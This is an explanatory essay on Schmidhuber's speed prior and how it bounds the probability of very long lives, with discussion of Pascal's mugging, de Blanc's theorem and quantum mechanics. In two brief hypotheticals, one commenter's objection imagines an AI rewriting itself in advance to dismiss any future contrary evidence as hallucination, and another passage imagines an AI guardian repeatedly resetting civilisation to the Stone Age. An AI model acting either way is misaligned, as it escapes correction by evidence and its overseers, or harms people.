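The Solomonoff prior has such a heavy tail because it doesn't depend on how long programs run. If a 100-bit program can print the record of a 3↑↑↑3-year life, that life gets a prior of about 10^−30, even though a computer printing one year per step would need 3↑↑↑3 steps to finish. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that also depends on the number of steps. He devoted a later paper, *The Speed Prior* (2002), to it. The comment about early agents used this prior as a model for doubting very long lifespans.

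### Sharing out a computer's time

The speed prior grew out of a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search tries every possible program until one prints a solution. Because some programs run forever, it gives each one a time limit and keeps raising the limits. In the version described in *The New AI*, a later overview by Schmidhuber, the search starts with a total time T and runs each program for a share of T that depends on how promising it seemed at the start, such as 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles T and starts again.

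Suppose a 20-bit program could find the factors in 1,000 steps. It gets about a millionth of the time, so it succeeds once T passes roughly a billion, and the whole search takes a few billion steps. The search takes a few million times as long as the program, and that factor stays the same even if a larger number takes the program a million steps.

Schmidhuber's algorithm FAST is Levin search without the step that checks whether a program's output solves a given problem. It works in phases, and in phase i a program of ℓ bits runs for up to 2^(i−ℓ) instructions. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 instructions and an 8-bit program gets four. Phase 11 starts every program again from the beginning and lets each run twice as long. Restarting only about doubles the total running time, because all the earlier phases together take about as long as the latest one.

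FAST eventually prints every finite string that any program can print. Each program that prints a given string has a score equal to its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The string first appears in the phase whose number is the lowest of these scores, rounded up. An extra bit of length therefore delays a string by one phase, as does doubling the running time.

### From phases to probabilities

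Schmidhuber postulates that the total prior of all strings the fastest method can't produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so each should be half as probable as the last. Phase 1 gets a probability of 1/2, phase 2 gets 1/4, and phase i gets 2^−i. The phases after phase i then have a total probability of 2^−i. Phase i takes a time of about 2^i, so this total is roughly inversely proportional to time, as the postulate requires.

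Within a phase, each program that has printed a string x counts for 2^−ℓ, as it does in the Solomonoff prior. The speed prior of x, written S_Fast to keep it apart from the survival function, is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i × Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the first sum runs over all phases i, and the second runs over the programs p whose output in phase i begins with x.

Suppose a toy machine has only three programs, each two bits long. Program A prints the record of a 4-year life in 4 steps, and program B prints the record of a 64-year life in 64 steps. Program C simulates a body in some detail, so it takes 1,024 steps to print the record of an 8-year life. In phase i, each program gets 2^(i−2) instructions. Program A therefore finishes for the first time in phase 4 and again in every later phase. Its total weight is 1/4 × (1/16 + 1/32 + …) = 1/32.

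| Program | Life | Steps | First phase that finishes it | Speed prior | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 4 | 4 | 1/32 | 93.8% |
| B | 64 years | 64 | 8 | 1/512 | 5.9% |
| C | 8 years | 1,024 | 12 | 1/8,192 | 0.4% |

The Solomonoff prior would assign the three lives equal probability. Under the speed prior, the 64-year life is 16 times as probable as the 8-year life because it takes a sixteenth of the computation.

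If program B were one bit longer, its prior would be a quarter as large. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that any program of length ℓ that prints x in t steps adds 2^−2ℓ/t to S_Fast(x), up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program gets both less time and less weight in each phase. They proposed a variant, S_Kt, in which each program adds 2^−ℓ/t, so an extra bit only halves the prior.

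The variant also satisfies the postulate. If no program can print a string within t steps, every program that prints it adds less than 2^−ℓ/t to the string's prior. The 2^−ℓ terms for all such strings sum to at most one, so the strings together get at most 1/t. A program that prints one year per step can therefore give a life of 3↑↑↑3 years a prior of at most 1 in 3↑↑↑3, compared with about 10^−30 under the Solomonoff prior.

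### How long the universe should last

Schmidhuber assumed that some program computes the entire history of the universe, and asked how much longer it will run. Any program that has printed the history so far first gets that far in some phase, and each later phase lets it run twice as long as the one before but is half as probable. Given that the program has reached the present, the chance that it gets at least twice as much time is therefore 1/2, and the chance that it gets at least 2^n times as much is 2^−n.

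Under the speed prior, if every year of history takes the same amount of computing, the probability that the universe will last 2^n times its present age is at most 2^−n. One commenter offered the worried driver a future of 100 trillion years, which is about 7,000 times the present age of the universe, so its probability is at most 1 in 4,096. The probability of an infinite future is zero. Schmidhuber noted that this prediction differs from that of mainstream physics and that nobody can verify it.

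The bound is on running time, so it carries over to years only if later years take at least as much computing as earlier ones. If they take more, as they might in an expanding universe, doubling the age more than doubles the running time, and a long future is even less likely. Schmidhuber makes an exception for the case in which the early states of the universe are for some reason much harder to compute than the later ones and we are still in an early state. The universe could then grow many times older with little extra computing.

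A formula shows how much the exception can matter. Suppose that starting the universe takes as much computing as K ordinary years, and that it is now a years old. The computing done so far is worth K + a years, so the chance of at least t more years is roughly

(K + a)/(K + a + t)

If starting the universe took as much computing as running it has taken since, K equals a, and the chance that it reaches twice its present age rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If starting it took a million times as much computing as running it has, the universe could easily reach a hundred thousand times its present age.

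### The same rule for a single life

We can apply the bound to an agent in year 30 of its life if we assume that a program prints the doctor's record of the agent's life at a steady rate. A life of 10^10 years is about 3.3 × 10^8 times as long as the life so far, so its probability is about 3 × 10^−9.

The rule behind this figure is simple. Suppose the agent's prior chance of living at least t years is 1/t. Once it has lived a years, the chance that it lives at least t more is

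(1/(a + t)) ÷ (1/a) = a/(a + t)

This is the same rule Gott derived by treating the present as a random moment. Here the agent makes no assumption about where in its life the present falls. It starts with a prior over its lifespan, removes the lifespans it has already outlived, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A doctor who shares the prior and watches from outside will get the same answer by the same calculation, so the two have no reason to bet against each other.

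The early-agent objection therefore doesn't apply to this rule. The agent can agree that being in year 30 is no evidence against a life of 10^10 years. It thinks such a life is improbable because few lives of any kind would last that long under its prior. In a large population of agents whose lifespans matched the prior, about three in every billion who reached year 30 would reach year 10^10.

The rule can also limit the weight of a claim about an agent's own future, as the leverage penalty was meant to do for claims about the mugger's victims. Under the leverage penalty, the expected number of lives that an offer could save is about one, however many lives the mugger names. For the agent in year 30, a chance of t more years is worth t × 30/(30 + t) years, which is always less than 30. Someone who threatens to take away 3↑↑↑3 years therefore can't make the threat count for more than 30 years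 by naming a larger number, although the sum over all possible lifespans is still infinite.

The speed prior differs from the leverage penalty in two ways. The leverage penalty depends on how much the agent's choices affect, while the speed prior makes a long life improbable even for an agent that can do nothing about it. Under the speed prior, the value of a long future also grows with the agent's age, so at 3,000 the agent should treat the same threat as worth up to 3,000 years. This seems sensible if the agent knows nothing else, since an agent that has lasted 3,000 years has better evidence that it can last.

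### Years lived and steps computed

All of this assumed that a program takes at least one step for each year. That depends on what the program has to print. The doctor could record only the length of each life, writing "100" or "7,625,597,484,987". The second number is 3↑↑3, which a computer can compute in a few dozen multiplications, so a speed prior over such entries would hardly penalise a life of 3↑↑3 years. Writing out 3↑↑4 in full would still take trillions of steps, but the doctor could write it in arrow notation with only four symbols.

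This problem does not arise for the agent's own experience. If the agent sees at least one new thing each year, any program that prints everything it sees needs at least one step per year. The speed prior limits the probability of long lives only if it is defined over something like this stream of experience, in which every year has to appear.

Even then, the number of steps needed to simulate a year can vary enormously. Suppose that simulating a year of life down to the atoms takes 10^20 steps and that a crude simulation takes 10^6. A hundred detailed years take 10^22 steps, and ten billion crude years take 10^16. If the two programs are equally long, the ten-billion-year life is a million times as probable. One contributor to the online discussion *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* observes that such a prior would strongly favour low-fidelity simulations,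 but isn't sure whether that counts against it. Favouring them is at least awkward for an agent worried about long lives, because the long lives that take the fewest steps would be dull and poorly simulated.

The agent's experiences so far limit how crudely a program could have simulated its past, but they don't limit its future in the same way. The program could simulate the first thirty years in full and then switch to something that takes less computing, such as a long sleep or the same afternoon repeated. This is another case of Schmidhuber's exception, with the hard-to-compute states in the agent's youth. If each later year took a thousandth as much computing as an early one, the agent's chance of reaching year 10^10 would rise from three in a billion to about three in a million.

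The speed prior's main penalty on a human life may come from computing the universe that contains it. The shortest program that prints a person's experiences probably doesn't start at the person's birth, because it would then have to contain a description of the newborn, and the human genome alone holds about six billion bits. A program that starts with simple laws and computes a whole universe gets a much smaller penalty, even though it runs far longer. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. With around 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and 13.8 billion years of history, this allows roughly 4 × 10^121 operations. If each operation takes one step, running all of them reduces the program's weight under S_Fast as much as adding about 200 bits to its length. Specifying the right person in this history adds perhaps another 400 bits,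 and the total is still tiny compared with six billion.

The clock should then start at the Big Bang instead of at the agent's birth. If each year of cosmic history costs the same, K is 13.8 billion years, and the agent's chance that the computation runs for ten billion more years is

13.8/(13.8 + 10) ≈ 0.58

So the figure of three in a billion may be wrong by a factor of nearly 200 million. The penalty becomes severe only for lives much longer than the age of the universe. Living a further 10^50 years would have a probability of about 10^−40.

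The universe also takes about as long to compute whether or not the agent is alive in it. A program that prints a hundred years of life followed by ten billion years of death takes as long as one that prints ten billion years of life. The speed prior therefore doesn't help the agent estimate how likely it is to be alive if the universe is still running. For that it needs evidence about ageing and accidents, or the differences in program length that the Solomonoff prior also counts. The speed prior does lower the probability that anything will exist so far in the future.

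*Efficient Induction*, an online essay, considers the alternative of ruling out every hypothesis that a computer can't run efficiently, but objects that efficiency depends on the size of the universe a hypothesis describes. The rule would in effect cap the size of the universe. The speed prior at least has no such cap, since it makes larger and longer-lasting universes gradually less probable but never impossible, so long as they are finite.

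### A weight for every step

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* proposed another way to use running time. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, divided equally among the t steps it takes before it stops, so each step has a weight of (2^−ℓ)/t. The commenter pictured one computer that gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^−ℓ share of its time and restarts any program that stops. The weight of a step is the fraction of the computer's time spent on it.

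To judge which universe you are in, you count the steps in each program that correspond to an observer who sees exactly what you see. A program with n such steps gets a weight of 2^−ℓ × n/t. For the agent in year 30, suppose that two programs of the same length ℓ print a 100-year life and a ten-billion-year life, at one step per year. The present is one step in 100 of the first program and one in 10^10 of the second, so the long life has a probability of about 10^−8. The agent would get the same result by starting from even odds and assuming that the present is a random moment, because dividing by t treats the present step as a random draw from all the program's steps.

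Under the speed prior, reaching year 10^10 is also about 10^8 times less probable than reaching year 100, so it is easy to confuse with the per-step rule. But the speed prior penalizes a program only for the steps up to the point in question. In year 30 the two programs have printed the same thirty entries in the same time, so they are still equally probable, and the agent doubts only that the longer one will get the time to finish. The per-step rule gives the longer program less weight even if it is certain to finish, and it gives zero weight to any single moment of a program that never stops. That brings back the trouble with Mallah's argument, in which every moment of an endless life counts as proof that the life will end.

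The commenter who proposed the rule looked for odd results and found several. An observer whose mind takes more steps to run counts for more than a smaller one, which seems arbitrary. The rule favours universes with many inhabited planets whose civilisations almost never spread to the stars, because a civilisation that spread would use steps on observers unlike us. It gives even more weight to universes full of computers running simulated people, since our own universe, if it is what it appears to be, uses hardly any of its steps on observers. It also raises the probability of a history in which something, perhaps an AI guardian, repeatedly returns civilisation to the Stone Age, so that people like us appear again and again.

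The speed prior avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. A larger universe may contain more people like you, but it also takes more steps to compute, so only the density of such people matters. This is an advantage over the self-indication assumption, but the same feature also makes the speed prior favor simulations.

A later comment on the same page describes a variant that leaves running time out of the weight. A second program picks out the steps that make up an observer, and the weight is 2 to the power of minus the combined length of the two programs, much as in UDASSA. According to the comment, this removes the preferences for very large universes and for dense simulations, and leaves only a weakened version of the doomsday argument. It also removes the penalty on long lives, because being in year 30 doesn't change the odds of a long life versus a short one, as with UDASSA.

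### How well the speed prior predicts

S_Kt gives endless histories a probability of zero, but it still predicts an immortal agent's life quite well. If a short program prints endless 1s at one per step, the prior probability of living at least n years is proportional to 1/n. After n years, the agent therefore gives itself an n/(n + 1) chance of surviving another year and a chance of about 1/n of stopping. Over ten billion years, these yearly chances of stopping add up to less than 24. The agent's confidence that it will survive the coming year approaches certainty, although it remains sure that it will stop eventually.

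Filan and colleagues proved general results of this kind. If a program can generate a sequence in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length (polynomial time), then a predictor using either speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For sequences with a random element, if the probabilities are easy enough to estimate, the number of extra errors S_Kt makes over n predictions, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than the square root of n log n. They left open whether S_Fast does as well on random sequences, but suspected that it doesn't.

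These guarantees apply to predictions of the next entry, and their error bounds contain constants that depend on the environment. They give an agent in year 30 with enough experience good reason to trust the prior about year 31. They don't show that 1/t is the right tail for year 10^10, because two priors can agree closely about each coming year for centuries and still disagree completely about the distant future.

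Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a speed prior can be computed to any accuracy, because slow programs can't contribute much to it. One can stop after enough phases and know how small the error is. Filan and colleagues found that computing S_Fast takes exponential time in the length of the string, and that their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. On sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, computing S_Fast takes only polynomial time.

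No method can compute either prior in polynomial time for every string. The proof is by contradiction. If such a method existed, we could use it to quickly generate a sequence in which every entry is the one to which the prior assigns the lower probability. The prior should make only a few errors on a sequence that can be generated quickly, but it would be wrong about every entry in this one.

In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied how a quantum computer could speed up the calculation of a simplified speed prior, which considers only programs as long as the string itself and stops after a fixed number of phases. An ordinary computer has to try about 2^n programs for a string of n symbols, while a quantum computer could do it in about 2^(n/2) steps, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. For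 a record of 100 years, this reduces the work from roughly 10^30 steps to 10^15. They conjectured that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, in which case an exponentially greater speedup is very unlikely. The agent can therefore calculate its odds in principle, but for any realistic stream of experience it will have to use something like a/(a + t) instead.

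### Why running time should count

Schmidhuber's main argument for the postulate concerns whoever or whatever computes the universe. A programmer with limited resources who wanted to run every possible universe would sensibly use FAST. Alternatively, the programmer might be searching for something else and compute us as a by-product. In either case, Schmidhuber thinks it reasonable to expect that the more computing something takes, the less likely it is to be computed. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this to an everyday computer, which produces most of its data within microseconds, some in seconds, a few files in hours and very few in days.

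The comparison supports a prior that falls as running time grows, but not any particular rate. The rate doesn't follow from FAST either. If FAST ran forever, it would complete every phase, including the ones in which universes last for 3↑↑↑3 years. The long futures are improbable only because Schmidhuber also assumes that each phase is half as likely as the one before. A programmer with a large budget might well be persistent enough to make each phase 90 percent as likely as the one before. The agent in year 30 would then have about a 5 percent chance of reaching year 10^10, compared with three in a billion under Schmidhuber's assumption.

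*The New AI* gives a more cautious version of the postulate, in which the prior of everything that takes longer than t should be "at most inversely proportional" to t. The prior can then fall faster than 1/t but not more slowly, which excludes the 90 percent case without adding a new reason against it.

Schmidhuber has another reason that doesn't involve a programmer. Nobody can use a prior that depends on incomputable quantities, so anyone who wants to make predictions has to take computing time into account somehow. Other researchers do this by allowing only programs that finish in polynomial time, for example, but he considers such limits arbitrary. This is a good argument for using the speed prior as a practical tool, but a weaker one for believing that the world itself is unlikely to require a lot of computation. An agent can't compute a life of 10^50 years because its own resources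 are limited, and the laws of physics may have no similar limit.

### The trouble with quantum mechanics

The best evidence against the speed prior comes from physics. Describing the state of n quantum bits, or qubits, can take 2^n numbers, so an ordinary computer that simulates quantum mechanics step by step may need exponentially many steps. Describing 300 qubits can take about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the galaxies we could reach. Describing everything in those galaxies could take something like 2^(10^80). The estimate of 4 × 10^121 steps for the history of the universe is based on one step per physical operation, so an ordinary computer might need far more.

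If the speed prior penalizes quantum mechanics for all those steps, it makes the full theory so improbable that no evidence a person could gather would overcome the penalty. Someone who accepts the speed prior would have to conclude that the universe imitates quantum mechanics only where doing so takes little computation. Most experiments can't rule this out, because an ordinary computer can reproduce their results fairly easily.

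Schmidhuber accepts this consequence and predicts that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would need too many resources. In the lecture he allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, but he doubts that anyone will build a general-purpose quantum computer that can break cryptographic codes. He also predicts that a short and fast program produces apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, much as a short program prints the random-looking digits of π. *The New AI* says this prediction could be verified but not necessarily falsified by any given date, since a failure to find the pattern may only mean that the program is hard to discover.

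The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test, and the results so far count somewhat against it. In 2019 Google reported that a 53-qubit chip had completed a sampling task that would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. Other researchers then found much faster ways to do the task on ordinary computers, as Schmidhuber's view would suggest. But in December 2024 Google reported that its Willow chip made fewer errors as it spread each protected qubit over more physical ones. A large quantum computer needs this property, which is hard to reconcile with a universe that runs short of resources as the machine grows. A quantum computer that broke codes would be stronger evidence against the prediction, although a defender of the view could reply that there must be an undiscovered fast method for breaking them on an ordinary computer.

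The objection depends on which machine is used to count the steps. David Deutsch defined a quantum version of the universal machine in 1985, and on that machine a step of quantum mechanics takes about as much time as any other step. A contributor to *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* likewise holds that quantum mechanics should carry no penalty relative to classical physics. Catt and Hutter point out that a working quantum computer might refute the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that an ordinary computer with access to coin tosses can efficiently simulate any realistic model of computation. Without that thesis, the choice of machine matters much more for the speed prior than for the Solomonoff prior, because changing machines alters a program's length by a limited number of bits but can alter its running time exponentially.

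Switching to a quantum machine removes the penalty on quantum mechanics, and with it the prediction about quantum computers, but it doesn't affect the bound on long lives. On either machine, a history that takes twice as many steps gets half the prior, so a universe in which every year takes the same number of steps to compute still has at most one chance in 2^n of lasting 2^n times its present age. An agent can reasonably use known physics to choose the machine before asking about its own lifespan, because the choice doesn't determine how long the machine will run.

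## Whether a low prior on long lives solves the problem

Under the speed prior, an agent's chance of surviving to year n halves each time n doubles, provided that every year takes the same amount of computing. As a result, no single promise of a long life counts for much, however long the life. But the agent also has to add up all its possible lifespans, and the total should be finite. The prior should let the agent change its mind given good evidence, and the agent should have some reason to believe the prior besides wanting a finite total.

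### Adding up every lifespan

The prior S(t) = 1/t fails this test because its expected lifespan is infinite. The years from 101 to 200 add about 0.69 years to the expected lifespan, and so does every later doubling, including the one from 10^50 to 2 × 10^50.

Schmidhuber noted the same thing about GUESS, a coin-tossing version of the speed prior. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, a randomly chosen program may run for up to 2^i steps, and its remaining time halves whenever it reads another random bit. The initial allowance is two steps with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one step to the expected allowance, so the expected running time is infinite.

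An agent may not value every year equally, so it helps to compare the expected lifespan with the expected logarithm of the lifespan. In base 2, the logarithm counts doublings from one year, so a two-year life scores 1 and a 1,024-year life scores 10.

| Prior | Expected lifespan | Expected logarithm of lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (S(t) halves every year, starting from 1) | 2 years | 0.73 |
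| S(t) = 1/t² | about 1.64 years | 0.38 |
| S(t) = 1/t | infinite | 1.14 |
| Solomonoff | infinite | infinite |

The 1/t prior is good enough for an agent that cares about doublings of its lifespan, because the tenth doubling adds only about a thousandth to its total and the twentieth about a millionth, but the Solomonoff prior isn't, even for that agent. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an online essay, gives a short argument for this. A program that repeats some valued experience m↑↑↑m times has a prior of roughly a constant divided by m. Multiplying m↑↑↑m by 1/m gives a number that grows extremely fast with m, and taking the logarithm of m↑↑↑m first hardly slows the growth.

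The speed prior would give a finite expected lifespan if t years of life took t² steps to compute. The chance of surviving t years would then be about 1/t², as in the second row of the table. An agent that reread its entire diary every year might have such a life, because each year would take more steps to compute than the last. Even if t years took only t^1.01 steps, the expected lifespan at birth would still be finite, at about 100 years.

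But this works only if the later years of every possible long life take more and more steps to compute. Suppose the agent gives one trillionth of its belief to a program that computes each later year in the same number of steps, perhaps by repeating one afternoon forever. Then S(t) never falls below a fixed multiple of 1/t, and the expected lifespan is infinite again. The speed prior gives some weight to programs like that, so its penalty on computation doesn't make the expected lifespan finite.

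The difference matters for a thirty-year-old who has a one in 100 million chance of dying on each mile he travels by road. Under the 1/t² prior, he can expect to live about 30 more years, so his expected loss is roughly nine seconds of life per mile. Under the 1/t prior, his expected loss per mile is infinite.

### What it means to escape de Blanc's theorem

In the discussion of *Pascal's Muggle*, a commenter wrote that the speed prior "works" because it breaks one of de Blanc's assumptions. It does break one, because it can't have the computable lower bound that de Blanc requires. The prior shrinks with running time, and some short programs run for longer than any computable function of their length.

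The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the speed prior, but the prior's expected values may still not be finite, because the sum can diverge without de Blanc's assumptions, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The speed prior gives finite expected values for an agent that values doublings of its lifespan, but not for one that values years.

The total is infinite because of programs that would print years of life forever but run out of time, so that the record breaks off. Lives that end in a recorded death add only a finite number of years. Under S_Kt, the version of the speed prior that divides a program's weight by its running time, the programs that print n years of life followed by a death have a combined prior of at most about 2^−K(n)/n. Multiplying by n years leaves at most about 2^−K(n), and these terms have a finite sum.

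This is the missing probability that some researchers interpret as a chance of death and Wyeth and Hutter interpret as ignorance. If it is a chance of death, the survival function has a 1/t tail, so the expected lifespan is infinite. If the agent instead rescales its predictions to remove the missing probability, it has a positive chance of never dying, so the expected lifespan is again infinite.

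An infinite total doesn't always prevent a choice, because only the differences between options need to converge (a point made in a reply in the same discussion). An agent deciding whether to take a holiday in year 31 or year 32 can ignore the distant future, which is the same either way. But suppose a drug raises the agent's chance of reaching each later year by one part in a million and takes away as much happiness as 100 good years contain. Under the 1/t prior, an agent in year 30 would have to count years out to about 10^1,400,000 before the expected gain exceeded the loss. An agent that values all years equally has to count those years, so it takes the drug.

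A low prior on long lives does not solve the problem for every agent. If the prior gives some probability to lives longer than any given length, expected value is still infinite for an agent whose value grows fast enough with its lifespan. For example, if the probability of living past time t falls as 1/t², expected lifespan is finite, but an agent whose value grows with the square of its lifespan has infinite expected value.

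### A prior that no evidence can move

A thinner tail makes the sums smaller, but it also makes very long lives harder to believe in when they are real. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this problem with a mugger who asks a man for five dollars to save a googolplex people. The man assigns a probability of one in a googolplex to his being able to save that many, and he refuses to pay even after the mugger tears open the sky. He is willing to believe that the mugger runs the simulation they live in, but not that paying him would save that many lives.

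His reasoning is correct, given his prior. Overcoming that prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than a human brain can receive. Well before he received that much, it would be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the same experience. Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a person could receive in a century at 10^(10^26) to one, "at the absurdly most". He assumes a megabit of data per second and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. Those assumptions actually give a limit of around 10^(4 × 10^16) to one, but both figures are far below a googolplex.

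A 1/t prior on lifespans has the same weakness. Raising a probability of 1/t to about even odds takes log₂ t bits of evidence:

| Lifespan | Bits needed | Time to receive them at a megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 years | 33 | far less than a second |
| 3↑↑3 years | 43 | far less than a second |
| 3↑↑4 years | 12 trillion | 140 days |
| A googolplex of years | 3.3 × 10^100 | 10^87 years |

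An agent in year 30 gets about five of the 33 bits from having survived so far, which leaves 28. The doctor's tissue test, with its likelihoods of 90 and 20 percent, gives just over two. Thirteen independent tests that were as good at picking out agents with ten-billion-year lives would bring the agent to roughly even odds.

Real tests for ageing wouldn't do this, however many the agent took, because an agent that will die in year 10,000 could have tissues as healthy as one that will live for ten billion years. If the agent learned from perfect results only that it would live at least 1,000 years, its chance of reaching year 10^10 would still be one in ten million. The remaining bits would have to come from evidence about much rarer dangers, such as the deaths of stars. Such evidence is possible, so an agent with the 1/t prior can still learn that it has a ten-billion-year life.

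A life of a googolplex years is a real problem, because a physical theory could imply that one is possible. Under the leverage penalty, Yudkowsky's physicist had to reject his colleague's equations, even though they fitted all the data. An agent with a speed prior can accept the equations and use them to predict the next century, because the prior penalises a program only for the steps taken so far. It must still insist that the computation will stop long before year googolplex. This does much less damage to science than rejecting the equations, but no discovery could convince the agent that the computation will last that long.

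One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that probability theory allows a single observation to carry this much weight. If the victim had put the chance of seeing a torn sky at only one in 3↑↑↑3 if the mugger was lying, seeing it once would be enough. But as a reply noted, that would require eyes and a brain that almost never go wrong, and nobody has evidence that theirs are that reliable.

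### Paying without believing

One of Yudkowsky's two replies to the Muggle is that a leverage penalty lets the victim act sensibly without coming to believe the mugger. The torn sky raises the expected number of lives saved at least a billionfold, so the victim hands over the five dollars while telling the mugger that his story is almost certainly a lie. Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious" but better than ignoring the sky.

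Acting in proportion to the evidence works less well when the agent's own life is at stake. Suppose someone offers an agent in year 30 a treatment that will supposedly give it a googolplex of years. If the agent assigns the offer the highest probability that the 1/t prior allows, the offer is worth about 30 expected years. Evidence that is three times more likely if the offer is genuine, which any competent fraudster can produce, raises this to 90 years. An agent that otherwise expects to live 70 more years would then risk all of them on a treatment it considers almost certainly fake.

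A complexity penalty improves the threshold, though the agent would still die for something it doesn't believe. If the details of the offer take 20 bits to describe, the agent needs evidence of more than two million to one before it will stake its life.

Yudkowsky says that if the sky really opened, he himself would instead conclude that he had been wrong to give the mugger's story such a tiny prior, and would start listening. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 10^−100 and then see evidence that favors it by 10^10 to one. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 10^−90. He thinks you should instead question both the prior and the strength of the evidence, because an agent with a good prior would almost never see such strong evidence for something so improbable.

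Yudkowsky defends this as a consequence of limited computing power. A person might give a theorem a 50 percent chance of being true, then see a clever lemma that seems to imply it, and give the theorem and lemma together a 90 percent chance. Two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone, so the person has noticed that the first estimate was a mistake. A prior can be mistaken in the same way. The mugger then argues that if seeing the sky open would change the victim's mind, imagining it should change his mind now. Yudkowsky answers that the victim has a reason to think the prior was wrong only if the mugger shows him the evidence.

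This is how sensible people behave, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Yudkowsky says that an agent with a good prior shouldn't meet evidence this misleading until it is ten billion days old. That reassures a human, but ten billion days is only about 27 million years, so an agent that lives ten billion years could expect several hundred such coincidences. It would be a mistake for the agent to rethink everything each time.

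A commenter raised a more serious objection. Before the sky opens, an AI with this prior considers such a sight far more likely to be a hallucination than the work of an honest mugger. It therefore judges that its future self would be mistaken to abandon the prior, so it seems to have a reason to rewrite itself now to treat any such sight as a hallucination. Yudkowsky concedes that the revision step is "formally a tad underspecified". He first called the whole problem "semi-open", but changed this to "wide-open" after another commenter objected.

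An agent could try to avoid an improvised revision by building the doubt into its prior. It might give 99.9999 percent of its belief to a prior with a thin tail and the remaining millionth to one under which very long lives are fairly common. Strong evidence could then shift its belief from the first to the second. But even that millionth makes its expected lifespan infinite.

Let E be the strongest likelihood ratio that the agent could ever receive. Evidence can make a life of N years credible only if its prior probability is at least about 1/E. If the agent is to be able to learn that it has a long life, however long, S(t) can never fall below about 1/E, and the expected lifespan is infinite. So no prior can give an agent that values every year equally both a finite expected lifespan and the ability to learn that it has a life of any length. Giving up that ability seems the smaller loss,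 at least at first. Under a 1/t² prior, the ten-billion-year life needs only 66 bits of evidence, twice as many as under a 1/t prior, and the only lifespans the agent could never come to believe in are ones that nobody has yet had a reason to believe in.

### Choosing a prior for its results

None of this shows that a thin-tailed prior is correct. The commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* who objected to changing probabilities to fix a calculation of value said probabilities are "even less up for grabs" than values. Another doubted that decision theory should constrain which physical models we consider.

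The objection looks even stronger for lifespans. Suppose two agents have the same evidence about the same kind of body, but one values every year equally and the other values every doubling equally. If a prior has to produce finite expected values, the second agent may set the chance of reaching year t at 1/t, but the first needs a chance that falls faster, such as 1/t². At birth they would disagree by a factor of ten billion about the chance of reaching year 10^10. A doctor who didn't care how long either of them lived would have no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

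Yudkowsky accepts that probabilities should match reality, so he tried to describe a universe in which his penalty would be literally true. He wrote that this showed the complexity and leverage penalties are consistent with each other, not that we live in such a universe. That is fair, but consistency is a low standard, since a prior on which everyone dies at exactly 61 also meets it.

A better defence is that no prior comes from observation alone. If we consider every sequence of a hundred coin tosses equally likely, we learn nothing about the last toss from seeing 99 heads in a row. To learn anything, we have to start by favouring some patterns over others, and we usually favour simple ones. We can't justify this by saying that simple patterns have worked so far, because that assumes what we are trying to justify. So we already accept one feature of our priors partly because we couldn't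 learn without it.

But anyone who wants to learn from experience needs to favour some patterns, whatever their values, while only an agent that sets no limit on the value of more years needs a thin tail. That agent could remove the need by valuing years differently, but no change in values would let it learn from the coin if it thought every sequence of flips equally likely. Usefulness is also a weak guide to choosing a prior, because many strange priors would allow learning just as well as a preference for simplicity, and many different tails give finite totals.

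Someone in the discussion worried that the debate starts from the conclusion that one shouldn't pay the mugger, and would reach it even if paying were right. One reply used the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of repairing a boat at sea to argue that we can examine any of our beliefs, but only by relying on the others. Another added that it is less dangerous to start by rejecting a claim that has no evidence in its favour than one that has a lot. That seems right about the mugger's claim, but less clearly so about long lives, since an agent whose tissues show no ageing has at least some evidence of a long life.

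The most modest proposal is to use convergence only as a tiebreaker. In year 30, no evidence can distinguish a tail of 1/t from one of 1/t^1.01, so choosing the second would not contradict anything the agent knows. But requiring convergence doesn't determine how thin the tail should be. With an exponent of 2, an agent in year 30 can expect about 30 more years. With 1.5 it can expect 60, with 1.01 about 3,000, and with 1.00001 about three million. All of these are finite, but they would lead to very different lives. To have a reason to prefer one of them, the agent needs evidence about how bodies and machines fail, which would be just as relevant if every sum converged.

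### A ceiling on the value of a life

The obvious alternative is to leave the prior alone and change how the agent values years. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since expected utility then always converges. Suppose an agent values a life of N years at

U(N) = N/(N + 1,000)

A 100-year life is worth 1/11, a ten-billion-year life is worth almost 1, and no life is worth more than 1. This agent would not trade a guaranteed 100 years for a less than 1 in 11 chance of any longer life, even one of 3↑↑↑3 years. It can use the Solomonoff prior, or whatever prior the evidence supports, and still come to believe in a googolplex-year life if it has reason to.

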